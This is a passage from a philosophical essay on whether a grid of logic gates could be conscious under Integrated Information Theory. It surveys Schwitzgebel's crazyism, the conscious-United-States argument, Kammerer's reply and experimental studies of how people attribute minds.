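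A third repair is to split the concept in two. Nolan points out that a theory can become more believable when someone stops treating two things as one. Perhaps "consciousness" covers both an integrated causal structure, which the grid has, and a state that a creature can use in thought and action, which the grid lacks. Weatherson credits Peter Klein with a similar argument about knowledge. Some beliefs are justified and true by coincidence, like the one about the stopped clock, while others are justified in some sense because they are true. If these two kinds of belief are quite different, "justified true belief" may not be a natural category. A critic of IIT could likewise argue that "high Φ" lumps together two unrelated kinds of system, brains and grids.

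Splitting the concept might end the dispute over whether a large grid is *more* conscious than a person. But, like Aaronson's proposal to define a new word, it leaves open whether the grid feels anything.

The weaker version of IIT seems the best of the three for now, because it keeps the judgement about the grid and loses no support from existing experiments. But if researchers found that people still had experiences without wide broadcasting, and then ruled out other plausible conditions in the same way, the extra requirements would start to look like excuses for excluding the grid.

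### Coherent mistakes and lasting disagreements

Richard Brandt objected that people's initial confidence in a judgement gives us no reason to think it true, so reflective equilibrium might only make a set of prejudices consistent. For example, researchers convinced that only warm-blooded animals have feelings might study mammals and birds, find the brain mechanisms that go with pain in those animals, and conclude that fish feel nothing because their brains are built differently. The researchers' beliefs would fit together well but could still be wrong.

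Defenders reply that a view which has survived comparison with many rivals and findings is usually more credible than one that hasn't. They add that scientists can also start from stubborn errors, which doesn't make scientific methods worthless. The reply works well when new findings can expose the error. For example, if the researchers discovered that fish have the same mechanisms after all, they would have to revise some part of their view. The reply is weaker for the grid, because a mistaken belief about what experience requires could survive every experiment on creatures that can report their experiences.

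The result also depends on whose judgements we use. Weatherson mentions a study in which some people didn't share the standard philosophical intuition about knowledge. Some philosophers prefer the public's judgements about particular cases, because philosophers may have adjusted their own to suit their theories. Someone who has worked on IIT for years may no longer find a conscious grid surprising. Most of the public has never thought about logic gates, so their judgements would be less biased by theory but also less informed.

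Even careful people may reach different conclusions. Aaronson starts from examples of conscious and unconscious things, and Tononi starts from features of his own experience. Each could adjust his beliefs until they fit together, and the two might still disagree about whether the grid is conscious. Scanlon advises people in this position to find where their reasoning diverged and ask whether they would still make the same choice there. If both would, he accepts that their conclusions may be equally justified.

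In ethics, some philosophers are content with that result. It is harder to accept for consciousness if there is a fact about whether the grid feels anything, because then at least one of Aaronson and Tononi is wrong, however reasonable they both are. It is also hard to tell whether each has applied reflective equilibrium properly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, point out that philosophers have often invoked it but have almost never tried to define it formally. Aaronson and Tononi could still make their disagreement more useful by saying in advance which discoveries about the brain would make each less confident about the grid.

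## The view that every theory of consciousness is bizarre

Reflective equilibrium is supposed to end with a theory that fits people's considered judgements. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that no theory of consciousness can fit all the beliefs people find obvious, because some of those beliefs contradict each other. If he is right, critics can find a strange verdict in every developed theory, and finding one in IIT doesn't show that a rival would do better.

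He holds that every well-developed theory of how minds fit into the world conflicts with common sense (Universal Bizarreness), and that none of these theories has enough support to compel belief (Universal Dubiety). He first called the combination "crazyism", and expanded the argument in his 2024 book *The Weirdness of the World*.

### What counts as bizarre

A claim is bizarre, in Schwitzgebel's sense, if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put that belief into words. Mild doubt isn't enough. In the comments on his blog post *Is Crazyism Obvious* (2013), he explained that people ordinarily have no opinion about the exact strength of gravity and may slightly doubt that a particular basketball team will win next year's championship, but they firmly disbelieve that thermostats are conscious.

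Bizarre claims can be true and well supported. According to relativity, a twin who travels at nearly the speed of light and comes back will have aged less than the twin who stayed at home. Schwitzgebel calls a claim "wild" if it is bizarre and the evidence doesn't compel us to believe it. The claim that the world began five minutes ago is wild. A "theoretical wilderness" is a subject in which something wild must be among the core truths. Quantum mechanics may be one. On one interpretation, reality constantly splits into many worlds. If every other interpretation is also bizarre, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them, then something wild is true about quantum mechanics and nobody knows what it is. Schwitzgebel thinks the mind is a theoretical wilderness too.

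These terms help assess Tononi's comparison with Copernicus. In the same comments, Schwitzgebel wrote that the Sun-centred system was crazy when Copernicus proposed it, became merely bizarre around the time of Kepler, and is now neither. So people in 1543 could reasonably withhold belief from a theory that turned out to be right.

### Three accounts of pain

Materialism doesn't sound especially strange in outline. Schwitzgebel thinks it becomes strange when materialists answer specific questions, such as which creatures can feel pain. Building on a problem Lewis raised in 1980, he argues that each of the main answers has a consequence few people would accept.

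| What pain is | Bizarre consequence |
|---|---|
| A particular kind of brain activity | A Martian whose mind runs on hydraulics couldn't feel pain, however much it screamed, and an octopus probably couldn't either |
| Any state that damage tends to cause and that tends to make its owner withdraw and protect itself | A vast network of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills and controlling a puppet, could feel pain |
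| Any state that normally has those causes and effects in the creature's species or history | Whether someone is in pain now could depend on distant people or past events |

The second answer also implies that some people who seem to be in pain are not. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. His pain has none of the usual causes or effects, so on this account it wouldn't be pain.

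Lewis proposed the third answer to include both the madman and the Martian. The madman is in pain because he has the brain state that normally follows injury in humans, and the Martian is in pain because its hydraulic state normally follows injury in Martians. But this makes pain depend on what is normal. Schwitzgebel imagines a tyrant in pain who kills everyone in whom his current brain state works as pain, and spares a minority in whom it works as a tickle. The tyrant's pain would then become a tickle, although nothing in his brain had changed. If "normal" instead means what was normal in the past, two people could be identical in every molecule and scream equally loudly while only one was in pain.

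Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that these are the only three possible answers. IIT gives a fourth, since it identifies an experience with a causal structure rather than with neurons or a role in behaviour. On this view, a Martian could feel pain, and so could a network of cans, if their parts affected one another in the right way.

### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is the United States. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that materialists who accept that rabbits and strangely built aliens are conscious should also accept that some groups of people are. Such a group would have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its members.

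His book describes two kinds of alien. The supersquids of Sirius have a thousand detachable limbs, which contain most of their brain and communicate by flashes of light, so a single mind may be spread across miles of sea. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Both talk about their experiences as people do. If a materialist agrees that they are conscious, then a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and those parts can be animals. A conscious being also doesn't need to be very intelligent, since rabbits are conscious.

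Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, or a hundred trillion in all. The country has about three hundred million people, and an eye has about a hundred million light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans see is the work of other people, so he counts one three-hundredth of the stimulation of these cells as communication between people, which also comes to a hundred trillion connections.

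The comparison is loose because it counts cells in eyes rather than separate links between people, and people ignore most of what reaches their eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that much of the signalling between neurons has no further effect either, and that a mouse manages with fewer than a hundred million neurons. He also accepts that a large flow of information isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. He puts more weight on what the country does with its information, such as responding to attacks, counting its residents, watching for asteroids and stating its position to other countries. Materialists usually treat such abilities in an animal as signs of consciousness.

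A materialist can avoid the conclusion by denying that anyone is conscious, but that is at least as bizarre as a conscious country. Another option is to hold that consciousness requires language. This implies that dogs and babies feel nothing, and it may not even exclude the United States, since the country issues statements. A materialist can also hold that consciousness requires neurons, but this excludes the squids. Schwitzgebel himself regards the country's consciousness only as an open possibility.

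### Rules against minds made of minds

Another way to avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious is to hold that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. Under IIT, when systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. People are normally far more integrated than the groups they belong to, so under IIT the United States has no experience of its own.

In *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, Schwitzgebel (2012) objected that this only exchanges one set of counterintuitive results for another. His later book gives the example of an election with so many ballot measures that the voting system integrates more information than any voter's brain. Under the rule, the electorate would become conscious and every voter would stop being conscious. A single postal vote could trigger the change, yet the voters would go on talking and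 behaving exactly as before. Tononi and Boly later observed that it is harder for large systems to pass the test, which may make this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Schwitzgebel also questions one of Tononi's reasons for the rule, that it seems unintuitive for two people in conversation to form a third mind. Tononi allows that very simple devices may have a little experience, so he can't easily appeal to intuition here. Aaronson similarly complains that Tononi trusts common sense about the cerebellum but not about the grid.

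Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposed a narrower rule. A group lacks a conscious state that its organisation would otherwise give it if two conditions hold:

- some member has a job in the group that requires conscious thoughts about the group itself
- without anyone doing a job of that kind, the group would lose the organisation that seemed to make it conscious

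The United States meets both conditions. Its soldiers, officials and voters act as they do partly because they think about the country. If simple computers replaced them, or if they had no idea that they formed a country, the United States couldn't do the things that made it look conscious. The insects inside an anthead, by contrast, know nothing about it, so the rule allows the anthead to be conscious. The rule also allows a person to stay conscious in a case of Block's, where a tiny conscious creature takes over the work of one neuron in the person's brain. The creature may know whose brain it is in, but an ordinary neuron could do the same job.

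Kammerer defends the rule as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than an explanation needs. We don't credit a puppet with a mind, because the puppeteer's mind already explains its movements. Similarly, the thoughts of Americans already explain what their country does.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious*, called this the best defence of such a rule he had seen, but raised three problems. One is that the rule still allows some groups of people to be conscious, provided their members don't need to think about the group. His main point was that materialism probably implies consciousness in some actual or easily arranged group, and the United States was only the most promising example.

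His second problem concerns Leo, who processes video from an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious, and it sees the trench through his work. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. His thought about the group now seems necessary for his work, so by Kammerer's rule the group would stop seeing the trench. It would start again on Thursday, when Leo feels better, even though it received the same information all week. Kammerer could avoid this result by defining "requires" more strictly. But under a very strict definition, hardly any job would require conscious thought, and the rule might not exclude the United States.

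The third problem is that the appeal to simplicity may also rule out human minds. The movements of cells could in principle explain everything a person does, but nobody concludes that people have no minds. An explanation that refers to a group can also be simpler than one that refers to its members. An army lands on a particular beach because the beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and an account of every soldier's motives would be much longer.

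Kammerer shows that a materialist can deny that the United States is conscious without denying that squids or dogs are. That weakens Schwitzgebel's most striking example more than it weakens Universal Bizarreness, because Kammerer's rule has odd results of its own. Suppose tiny creatures in someone's brain continually steered that person into discussing a theorem too difficult for any human being. Kammerer accepts that the person would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. His rule also doesn't rule out that the grid is conscious, since its logic gates have no thoughts about the grid.

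### Souls, ideas and compromises

Theories that reject materialism also conflict with common sense. Schwitzgebel considers the form of dualism on which people have immaterial souls. If a soul can affect the brain, some neurons fire because of nonphysical events, which conflicts with what scientists and most other people believe about small pieces of matter. If it can't, people's decisions never move their bodies.

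Dualists must also say which creatures have souls, assuming that experience requires one. Schwitzgebel sees four options:

- Only humans have them, so a dog never feels pain. Descartes' opponents pictured him throwing a cat out of a window while insisting that it was a machine.
- Everything has one, including a lone hydrogen atom.
- There is a sharp line somewhere among the animals, so that toads might have souls and frogs might not.
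- Souls come in degrees, so that a snail half has one, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

Even Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher famous for defending common sense, thought that vegetables had immaterial souls and that physical objects had no causal power.

Idealism, the view that only minds and their ideas exist, is bizarre. George Berkeley, its best-known defender, acknowledged that nearly everyone believes houses and mountains exist whether or not anybody perceives them. Some philosophers look for a compromise. In the 1990s Chalmers tentatively suggested that even thermostats have experience or something like it, and that experience has no effect on how physical things behave. Others say the dispute is meaningless. Schwitzgebel finds that bizarre too, because it implies that nobody can sensibly ask whether part of a person might survive death.

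### Whether common sense contradicts itself

This survey can't prove that every possible theory is bizarre. Schwitzgebel presents Universal Bizarreness as the best explanation of why no philosopher has ever produced a detailed and wholly commonsensical account of mind and world. He prefers the explanation that common sense is incoherent on this subject. For example, it is common sense that there must be a sharp line, a blurred line or no line between creatures with souls and creatures without, but each option conflicts with common sense. He finds two other explanations less convincing. If such an account were missing only because it would be dull, at least a few philosophers should still have tried to sell it. If it were just hard to find, centuries of work should have brought steady progress towards it, but they haven't.

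*Philosophers' folly*, an essay on Substack, instead blames the way philosophers use common sense. It argues that ordinary people hold each of their beliefs in a particular setting, and that contradictions appear only when philosophers gather these beliefs together and draw long chains of conclusions from them. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard found that the Azande of Central Africa weren't troubled by contradictions he saw in their beliefs about witchcraft, because no practical situation forced them to face the problem.

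If common sense contradicts itself, some of its judgements about consciousness must be false, and the one about the grid could be among them. If common sense works only in familiar settings, it may not apply to the grid, because people never have to decide in ordinary life what a sheet of logic gates feels. Both explanations weaken the intuition about the grid, but neither gives a reason to think it false, since people could hold contradictory beliefs about souls and still be right about logic gates.

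A reader of *Is Crazyism Obvious* imagined that the missing idea might turn out to be so simple that people would wonder why they hadn't seen it. Schwitzgebel agreed that this would make his view false, but thought it unlikely.

### Three reasons for doubt

Schwitzgebel thinks none of the bizarre theories has overwhelming support. If one did, people could accept it, as they have accepted relativity. He divides the options into materialism, dualism, idealism and everything else, and doubts that any of the four deserves much more than 50% confidence, with more specific theories deserving less.

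Schwitzgebel's first reason is that experts disagree. Dennett and Block defended very different kinds of materialism, while Chalmers thinks materialism leaves something out. A philosopher who had studied every opposing argument might be entitled to ignore the disagreement, but Schwitzgebel says the field is too large for anyone to study them all. He compares the experts to four tipsters at a racetrack. One of them may be the best judge of how horses run on wet ground, but should still worry if the others, who know more about training or jockeys, have picked different horses.

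His second reason is that we lack a good method for choosing between these theories. Samuel Johnson claimed to refute Berkeley's idealism by kicking a stone, but an idealist would also expect the kick to hurt. The materialist J. J. C. Smart admitted that no experiment could distinguish his view from one on which souls exist and do nothing, so he appealed to simplicity. But idealism is arguably simpler still, since it does without matter. Materialists also disagree among themselves about which creatures are conscious. If one thinks experience requires a sophisticated brain and another thinks earthworms have a little experience, no measurement of a garden snail is likely to settle whether it feels anything.

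Schwitzgebel extended this worry to machines in *AI and Consciousness*, a book-length draft from 2025. He expects that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, without being able to tell which theories are right.

The third reason is that nobody understands the universe well enough to say how minds fit into it. Schwitzgebel compares us to fleas on a dog's back who watch a hair grow and conclude that they know how the universe works. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers a fundamental role. Physicists and philosophers also disagree about why the constants of nature allow life, and some suggest a creator or a vast number of other universes.

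This third argument has the least bearing on the grid, because someone can work on the pretty hard problem without deciding whether a creator chose the strength of gravity. The disagreement over the snail is more relevant because it is a version of that problem.

### What follows for the grid

A conscious sheet of switches is bizarre by Schwitzgebel's definition, since it is much like a conscious thermostat. But if every developed theory has bizarre consequences, this one can't be enough to refute IIT. In his 2013 post, Schwitzgebel criticised philosophers who treat bizarreness as a powerful objection to rival views, such as panpsychism or the idea that Block's nation of China could be conscious, while overlooking how widespread the problem is.

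That doesn't entitle anyone to believe that the grid is conscious. Schwitzgebel also holds that we are not ordinarily justified in believing something bizarre without compelling evidence. The verdict on the grid rests on what IIT's proponents call a conjecture, so in his terms it is "wild", as the claim that the Earth moves was in 1543.

The claim that something bizarre must be true is compatible with the claim that we should not believe bizarre things, because a person can be sure that one of several theories is true without believing any particular one. Similarly, someone who owns every ticket in a fair lottery can be sure that one will win without believing that any particular ticket will. Schwitzgebel recommends dividing one's confidence among the theories, though not equally. He would give almost none to the idea that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth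 birthday.

Doubt about theories also doesn't extend to everything they imply. Someone unsure whether consciousness requires wide broadcasting of information or living neurons can still be fairly confident that the grid feels nothing, because both theories imply it. Schwitzgebel's arguments are a reason not to be certain about the grid, but they don't make it as likely to be conscious as not.

"Crazyism" has come up in the debate over IIT. Tononi, Koch, Aaronson and others discussed the theory at a workshop at New York University in November 2015. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness* reports that Aaronson repeated his complaint about the cerebellum and called the strategy "heads I win, tails you lose". Tononi answered that "we have to be prepared to be extremely surprised". When Horgan published reactions to his account of the meeting, the journalist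 Oliver Burkeman pointed him to Schwitzgebel's paper. Burkeman took it to imply that any correct theory of consciousness will sound totally ridiculous.

Schwitzgebel would probably agree with that sentence, apart from its certainty. But it supports only the conclusion that sounding ridiculous doesn't disqualify IIT. It gives no reason to think IIT is true, because false theories can sound ridiculous too, and there are many more false theories than true ones. It also doesn't answer Aaronson's charge of inconsistency. Schwitzgebel himself says that IIT faces a range of rather serious objections, and he objects to its rule about overlapping systems, among other things.

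### Silence, and degrees of strangeness

A theory can avoid bizarre verdicts by not covering unusual cases. Schwitzgebel notes that many theories from neuroscience and psychology apply only to humans, or to creatures with similar nervous systems. He doesn't count these theories as well-developed accounts of mind and world, so they don't refute Universal Bizarreness. The restriction is fair, but it makes his thesis harder to test, because a defender could dismiss any theory without strange consequences as underdeveloped.

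A researcher who wants to know what changes in the brain under anaesthesia can reasonably say nothing about the grid, but anyone trying to say which systems are conscious still has to address it. Scientific American reported that Aaronson ranked IIT in about the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness because it was precise enough to be wrong. A theory has an advantage over IIT if it gives a principled reason for denying that the grid is conscious, but not if it only declines to discuss the case.

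A harder problem for Schwitzgebel is that theories may be bizarre to very different degrees. A reader of *Is Crazyism Obvious* complained that calling everyone crazy misses the point, since people aren't all equally crazy. Schwitzgebel's reply to Kammerer suggests that he agrees. He said there that the strange result about Leo wasn't decisive, because every theory in this area has some strange results, but that it still counted as a negative. The grid counts against IIT in the same way, and critics can compare IIT's total of strange results with those of its rivals.

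He gives no scale for that comparison. One reasonable measure is how much evidence a verdict contradicts. A theory on which dogs feel nothing contradicts a well-supported belief, while one on which a grid or a country feels something contradicts a belief that people hold just as confidently but with much less evidence. By this measure, the election is a worse result for IIT than the grid, because the voters who lost consciousness would still be awake and describing what they saw.

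## Where intuitions about consciousness come from, and how reliable they are

How much evidence supports the judgement that the grid feels nothing depends partly on how people reach that judgement. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied how people decide which things have feelings. Experimental philosophers survey other people's reactions to philosophical cases instead of relying on their own. Neither group has focused on cases like the grid, and Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, thinks it would be futile to ask the public about theories such as IIT. But their experiments show what leads people to say that more familiar things do or don't have feelings.

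### A robot, a frog and God

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. Each survey presented thirteen characters in all 78 possible pairs. In most surveys, respondents judged which character in each pair was more capable of one thing, such as feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, a frog, a family dog, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling.

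The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. Characters that people rated high on hunger also tended to get high ratings for fear, pain and pleasure. The researchers called this group "Experience". A second group, "Agency", included self-control, morality, memory and planning. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and Agency for another 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), the fetus and the man in the vegetative state had little Agency and came near the middle on Experience, perhaps because people disagreed about them.

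Kismet came close to the bottom on Experience, and a writer at Econlib concluded that most people don't think the robot is conscious at all. The survey can't show this, because respondents only made comparisons. Kismet would have come last whether people thought it felt nothing or just slightly less than a frog does. The researchers also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 needn't mean no experience.

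Consciousness was one of the eighteen capacities, and the survey described it as "having experiences and being aware of things". The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* shows how closely each capacity was associated with each group, on a scale where 1 is the closest. Hunger scored 0.97 for Experience and only 0.15 for Agency, but consciousness scored 0.71 for Experience and 0.69 for Agency. So people's ratings of consciousness were tied almost as closely to thinking and planning as to feeling. Anyone who judges this way will probably give the grid a low rating for consciousness because it can't plan or remember, although IIT doesn't treat these abilities as necessary for experience.

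The experience that IIT's proponents attribute to an inactive grid is also unlike any on the survey's list. Hunger, fear, pain and rage belong to creatures with needs, and according to both IIT and common sense, a grid feels none of them.

Sid K, a reader of Aaronson's blog, thought the intuition that something is conscious comes with empathy, ethical concern and a sense that the thing is intelligent and has intentions. Sid K asked whether Tononi would rather see a grid or a living human cerebellum destroyed. Another reader, Will, replied that destroying the cerebellum would presumably make its owner suffer, so the choice is weak evidence about whether the cerebellum has its own experience.

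Gray and colleagues found some evidence of such a bundle. The characters people most wanted to save from destruction tended to score high on both Experience and Agency, and the ones it would pain them most to harm scored especially high on Experience. But these correlations rest on only thirteen characters, and they can't show whether people care about things because they think those things have feelings, or attribute feelings to things they already care about.

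Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just two parts. SelfAwarePatterns' *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* describes studies that found three parts: bodily states such as hunger, social emotions such as pride, and a third group that includes perception and memory. An experience of empty space would probably belong with perception. The grouping matters because people seem much more willing to attribute perception than pain to a machine.

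### What a simple robot can see

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery compared philosophers with other people in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009). Wyrwa describes the design in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022). Participants read about either a human or a simple robot that had to find a red box among boxes of different colours and put it in front of a door. In one version, the human or robot succeeded, and participants rated from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes") whether it saw red. In the other, the box gave it an electric shock and it didn't try again, and participants rated whether it felt pain.

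Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but felt no pain. Philosophers treat both experiences as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people without philosophical training don't group them this way, and may not have the philosophers' concept at all.

A project to replicate 40 studies in experimental philosophy repeated the experiment and again found the difference between philosophers and other people. In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir found the same contrast between red and pain, even when they asked whether the robot was "experiencing" red.

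What the result means is less clear, because people who say that a robot sees red might mean only that it detects the colour, as a camera does. To test this, Fiala, Arico and Nichols let participants choose as many statements as they liked from a list that included both "detected green" and "saw green". Only 7 of 25 said that the robot saw green, but only 16 of 28 said that a normal human being did, which suggests that something was wrong with the list. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, repeated the study with 90 people, and 42% of those who read about the robot said that it saw the colour. When he reworded the choices so that they all referred to the box, slightly more than half did.

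Sytsma still defended his interpretation in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018). Michelle Liu suggested that people might take even "experiences red" to mean only that something happens to the robot. Wyrwa considers the question open. He thinks researchers would need to ask about the whole range of experiences, including sounds, smells and mental images, and about mental states that aren't experiences.

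The lack of an everyday word for phenomenal consciousness makes such studies harder. Reuter found 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large collection of American English, but about 13,000 came from academic articles and science blogs, and others meant being awake. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, he found only one use of such a word, by a nine-year-old reading a story, compared with 4,348 uses of "hurt" by children. Even "pain" may not mean to most people what it means to philosophers. In one study, participants considered a wounded soldier who feels nothing until after the battle, and 70.2% said that the soldier had pain during the battle but didn't feel it.

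If someone takes "Is the grid conscious?" to mean "Is it awake and responsive?", the correct answer is no, and Tononi could agree. This weakens Aaronson's appeal to what people meant by "conscious" before they had a theory, because many of them may have meant something other than having experiences. Chalmers thinks most people do recognise that there is more to consciousness than what it does, but he cites only informal surveys. But Aaronson and his readers know which meaning is at issue, and many of them still judge that the grid feels nothing.

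### Faces, movement and conversation

Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols proposed in 2011 that simple features, such as a face, responsive behaviour or distinctive kinds of movement, trigger a fast, automatic process that classifies a thing as an agent. On their account, this classification inclines people to attribute many kinds of mental state to the thing, including experiences, though slower, deliberate reasoning can overrule the inclination.

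They tested the idea by asking people to say yes or no, as quickly as possible, to whether insects, plants, artefacts and other things had various mental states. People took longer to deny conscious states to things that typically have the triggering features, such as insects, than to things that don't. We would expect this delay if they first had to resist an inclination to say yes.

Movement alone can incline people to attribute a mind to something. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as if they were people or animals, with one chasing or bullying another.

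Deliberate reasoning often makes people less willing to attribute consciousness to machines. Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008) describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which participants read about a robot that behaved exactly like a human. They were more willing to say that it had beliefs than that it felt happy. When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to answer that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological.

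Conversation may also incline people to attribute experience. ChatGPT has no face and doesn't move, but it answers questions and can write about feelings. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans, about two-thirds thought ChatGPT could have some degree of experience, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more to it.

The grid has no face, doesn't move and doesn't answer anyone, so the fast process wouldn't incline people to attribute experience to it, whether or not it had any. But lacking the impression that something is conscious is different from having the impression that it isn't. If Arico and his colleagues are right, people's confident denial must come from somewhere else, probably from slower reasoning, for instance that the grid is only hardware or that it does nothing intelligent. Such reasons assume that experience requires biology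 or intelligence.

Adam McKenty's kettle analogy shows how careful reasoning about consciousness could still go wrong. With more thought, people who could feel heat only in a kettle might replace their rule about plugs with the rule that anything that produces steam can be hot. The new rule would be better because it covers more cases, but it would still give the wrong answer about a dry frying pan. We avoid such mistakes about heat because we can feel it in many different objects, whereas each of us can feel only our own experience.

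In his reply, Aaronson added that the observable correlates of consciousness, such as intelligence, are what matter for the pretty hard problem. The experiments partly support him, because people seem to rely on features they can observe in many kinds of thing. But the people in McKenty's story could become excellent judges of which objects produce steam and still be wrong about which are hot.

### Companies, and the idea that a subject has no parts

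Some judgements about consciousness may depend on whether a thing seems to be one subject or many parts. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate how natural sentences about a company sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that sentences saying Acme Corp. believed, wanted or intended something averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences that attributed experiences to it, such as excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. A single word could make a large difference. The sentence saying that Acme regretted a decision averaged 6.1, but the one saying that it was "feeling regret" averaged 2.8.

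Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to groups. They thought people were responding to what a group is made of, but an unusual body alone didn't make people deny that something could feel. Participants who read about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind rated its ability to feel happy or sad at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme, a corporation.

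Sytsma and Machery found the same general pattern when they repeated the main test with 51 people, but suggested that people may have thought the company couldn't do the things that go with joy or pain, such as smiling or crying out. The researchers asked another 22 people about behaviour. Sentences such as "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored at least 6.2, while sentences about Acme eating a burrito or taking a nap scored 2.0 or less. People therefore see large differences between what companies and individuals can do, which might explain Knobe and Prinz's results. The enchanted chair, by contrast, could presumably act happy or sad.

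This explanation fits the view in The Brains Blog's *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that ordinary people understand mental states by what causes them and what they cause. People who think this way would deny that the grid is in pain because nothing makes it wince or withdraw, without considering whether it might have an experience that has no effects.

The findings on groups may also not be robust. Wyrwa reports that when later researchers matched the sentences more carefully, the difference between experiences and other mental states disappeared. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. Both were more reluctant to attribute experiences to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. Huebner and his colleagues argued that the intuition against group consciousness is partly cultural, so philosophers shouldn't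 rely on it to reject theories of mind.

Other intuitions vary less than one might expect. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe writes that he had expected philosophical intuitions to differ considerably between groups and situations, and was "completely caught off guard" when they didn't. Gray and colleagues also found fairly small differences. They made 234 comparisons between groups of respondents, such as men and women or older and younger people, and 23 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 12. But widespread agreement doesn't prove that an intuition is accurate, because everyone might share the same bias, as when people believed that the Earth didn't move.

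David Barnett proposed a different explanation in "The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind" (2008). He asked why it seems absurd for a pair of people to have an experience of its own. It can't be only that two is too few, since a billion people don't seem much better. He didn't think changing the kind of parts or their arrangement would help either. He concluded that people tacitly assume a conscious subject must be simple, meaning that it has no parts. He thought this assumption explains reactions to examples such as Block's nation of China.

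If Barnett is right, the grid would seem incapable of experience because people think of it as a million separate gates and assume that a conscious thing can't be made of parts. But a brain has billions of neurons, so the same assumption counts against brains. Barnett later argued that people really are simple, meaning that they have no parts, and therefore aren't brains or bodies. Someone who thinks brains are conscious must reject the assumption, and can't rely on an intuition that depends on it.

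The philosopher Andrew Bailey replied in 2014 that other explanations work just as well and don't require subjects to be simple. Perhaps there is no such object as a pair of people, only the two people. Or perhaps no conscious being can be part of another, which is close to IIT's rule about overlapping systems. Neither explains the reaction to the grid, though, because a grid is as much a single object as a brain is, and few people think its gates are conscious.

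The enchanted chair is also a problem for Barnett's hypothesis, since a chair has parts but people said it could be happy. He could answer that they imagined a simple spirit living inside it. A better test would be to describe the same robot to some people as one machine and to others as a million cooperating parts. If only the second description made people deny that it had feelings, that would support the hypothesis. Barnett relied mainly on his own reactions to imagined cases, so his explanation is much less well tested than the one based on faces and behaviour.

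### Whether the intuition can be explained away

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Suppose someone believes a house is haunted, then learns that a hypnotist planted the belief. The house might still be haunted, but they no longer have a reason to think so.

Chalmers has discussed a debunking argument that would apply to all beliefs about consciousness. It arises from what he calls the "meta-problem", which is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Scientists might be able to solve the meta-problem without first solving the hard problem, because it concerns what people think and say. The argument's first premise is that scientists can correctly explain our beliefs about consciousness without mentioning consciousness. The second is that if they can, those beliefs aren't justified.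 The conclusion is that our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

Some philosophers accept this argument and conclude that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. Chalmers doesn't, although he takes the argument seriously. Tononi can't use it against Aaronson, because it would also undermine his own starting points, that experience exists and is a single whole, which are beliefs about consciousness too.

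Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. Many arguments for the hard problem use "philosophical zombies", imaginary beings physically just like us but without experience. *Zombie Intuitions* examined whether the word "zombie" itself affects people's judgements. Zombies in films are mindless, and readers might carry over this association even when the description says that these zombies behave exactly like us. The study found that people responded differently when the same kind of being was called a "duplicate". This suggests that some of the intuition comes from the word, though it doesn't show that such beings are impossible.

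A similarly narrow argument against the intuition about the grid could run as follows:

1. People judge that a thing has no experience when it lacks the signs they look for, such as a face, movement, responses or a living body.
2. The grid would lack these signs whether or not it had experience.
3. So people would judge that the grid has no experience whether or not it had any.
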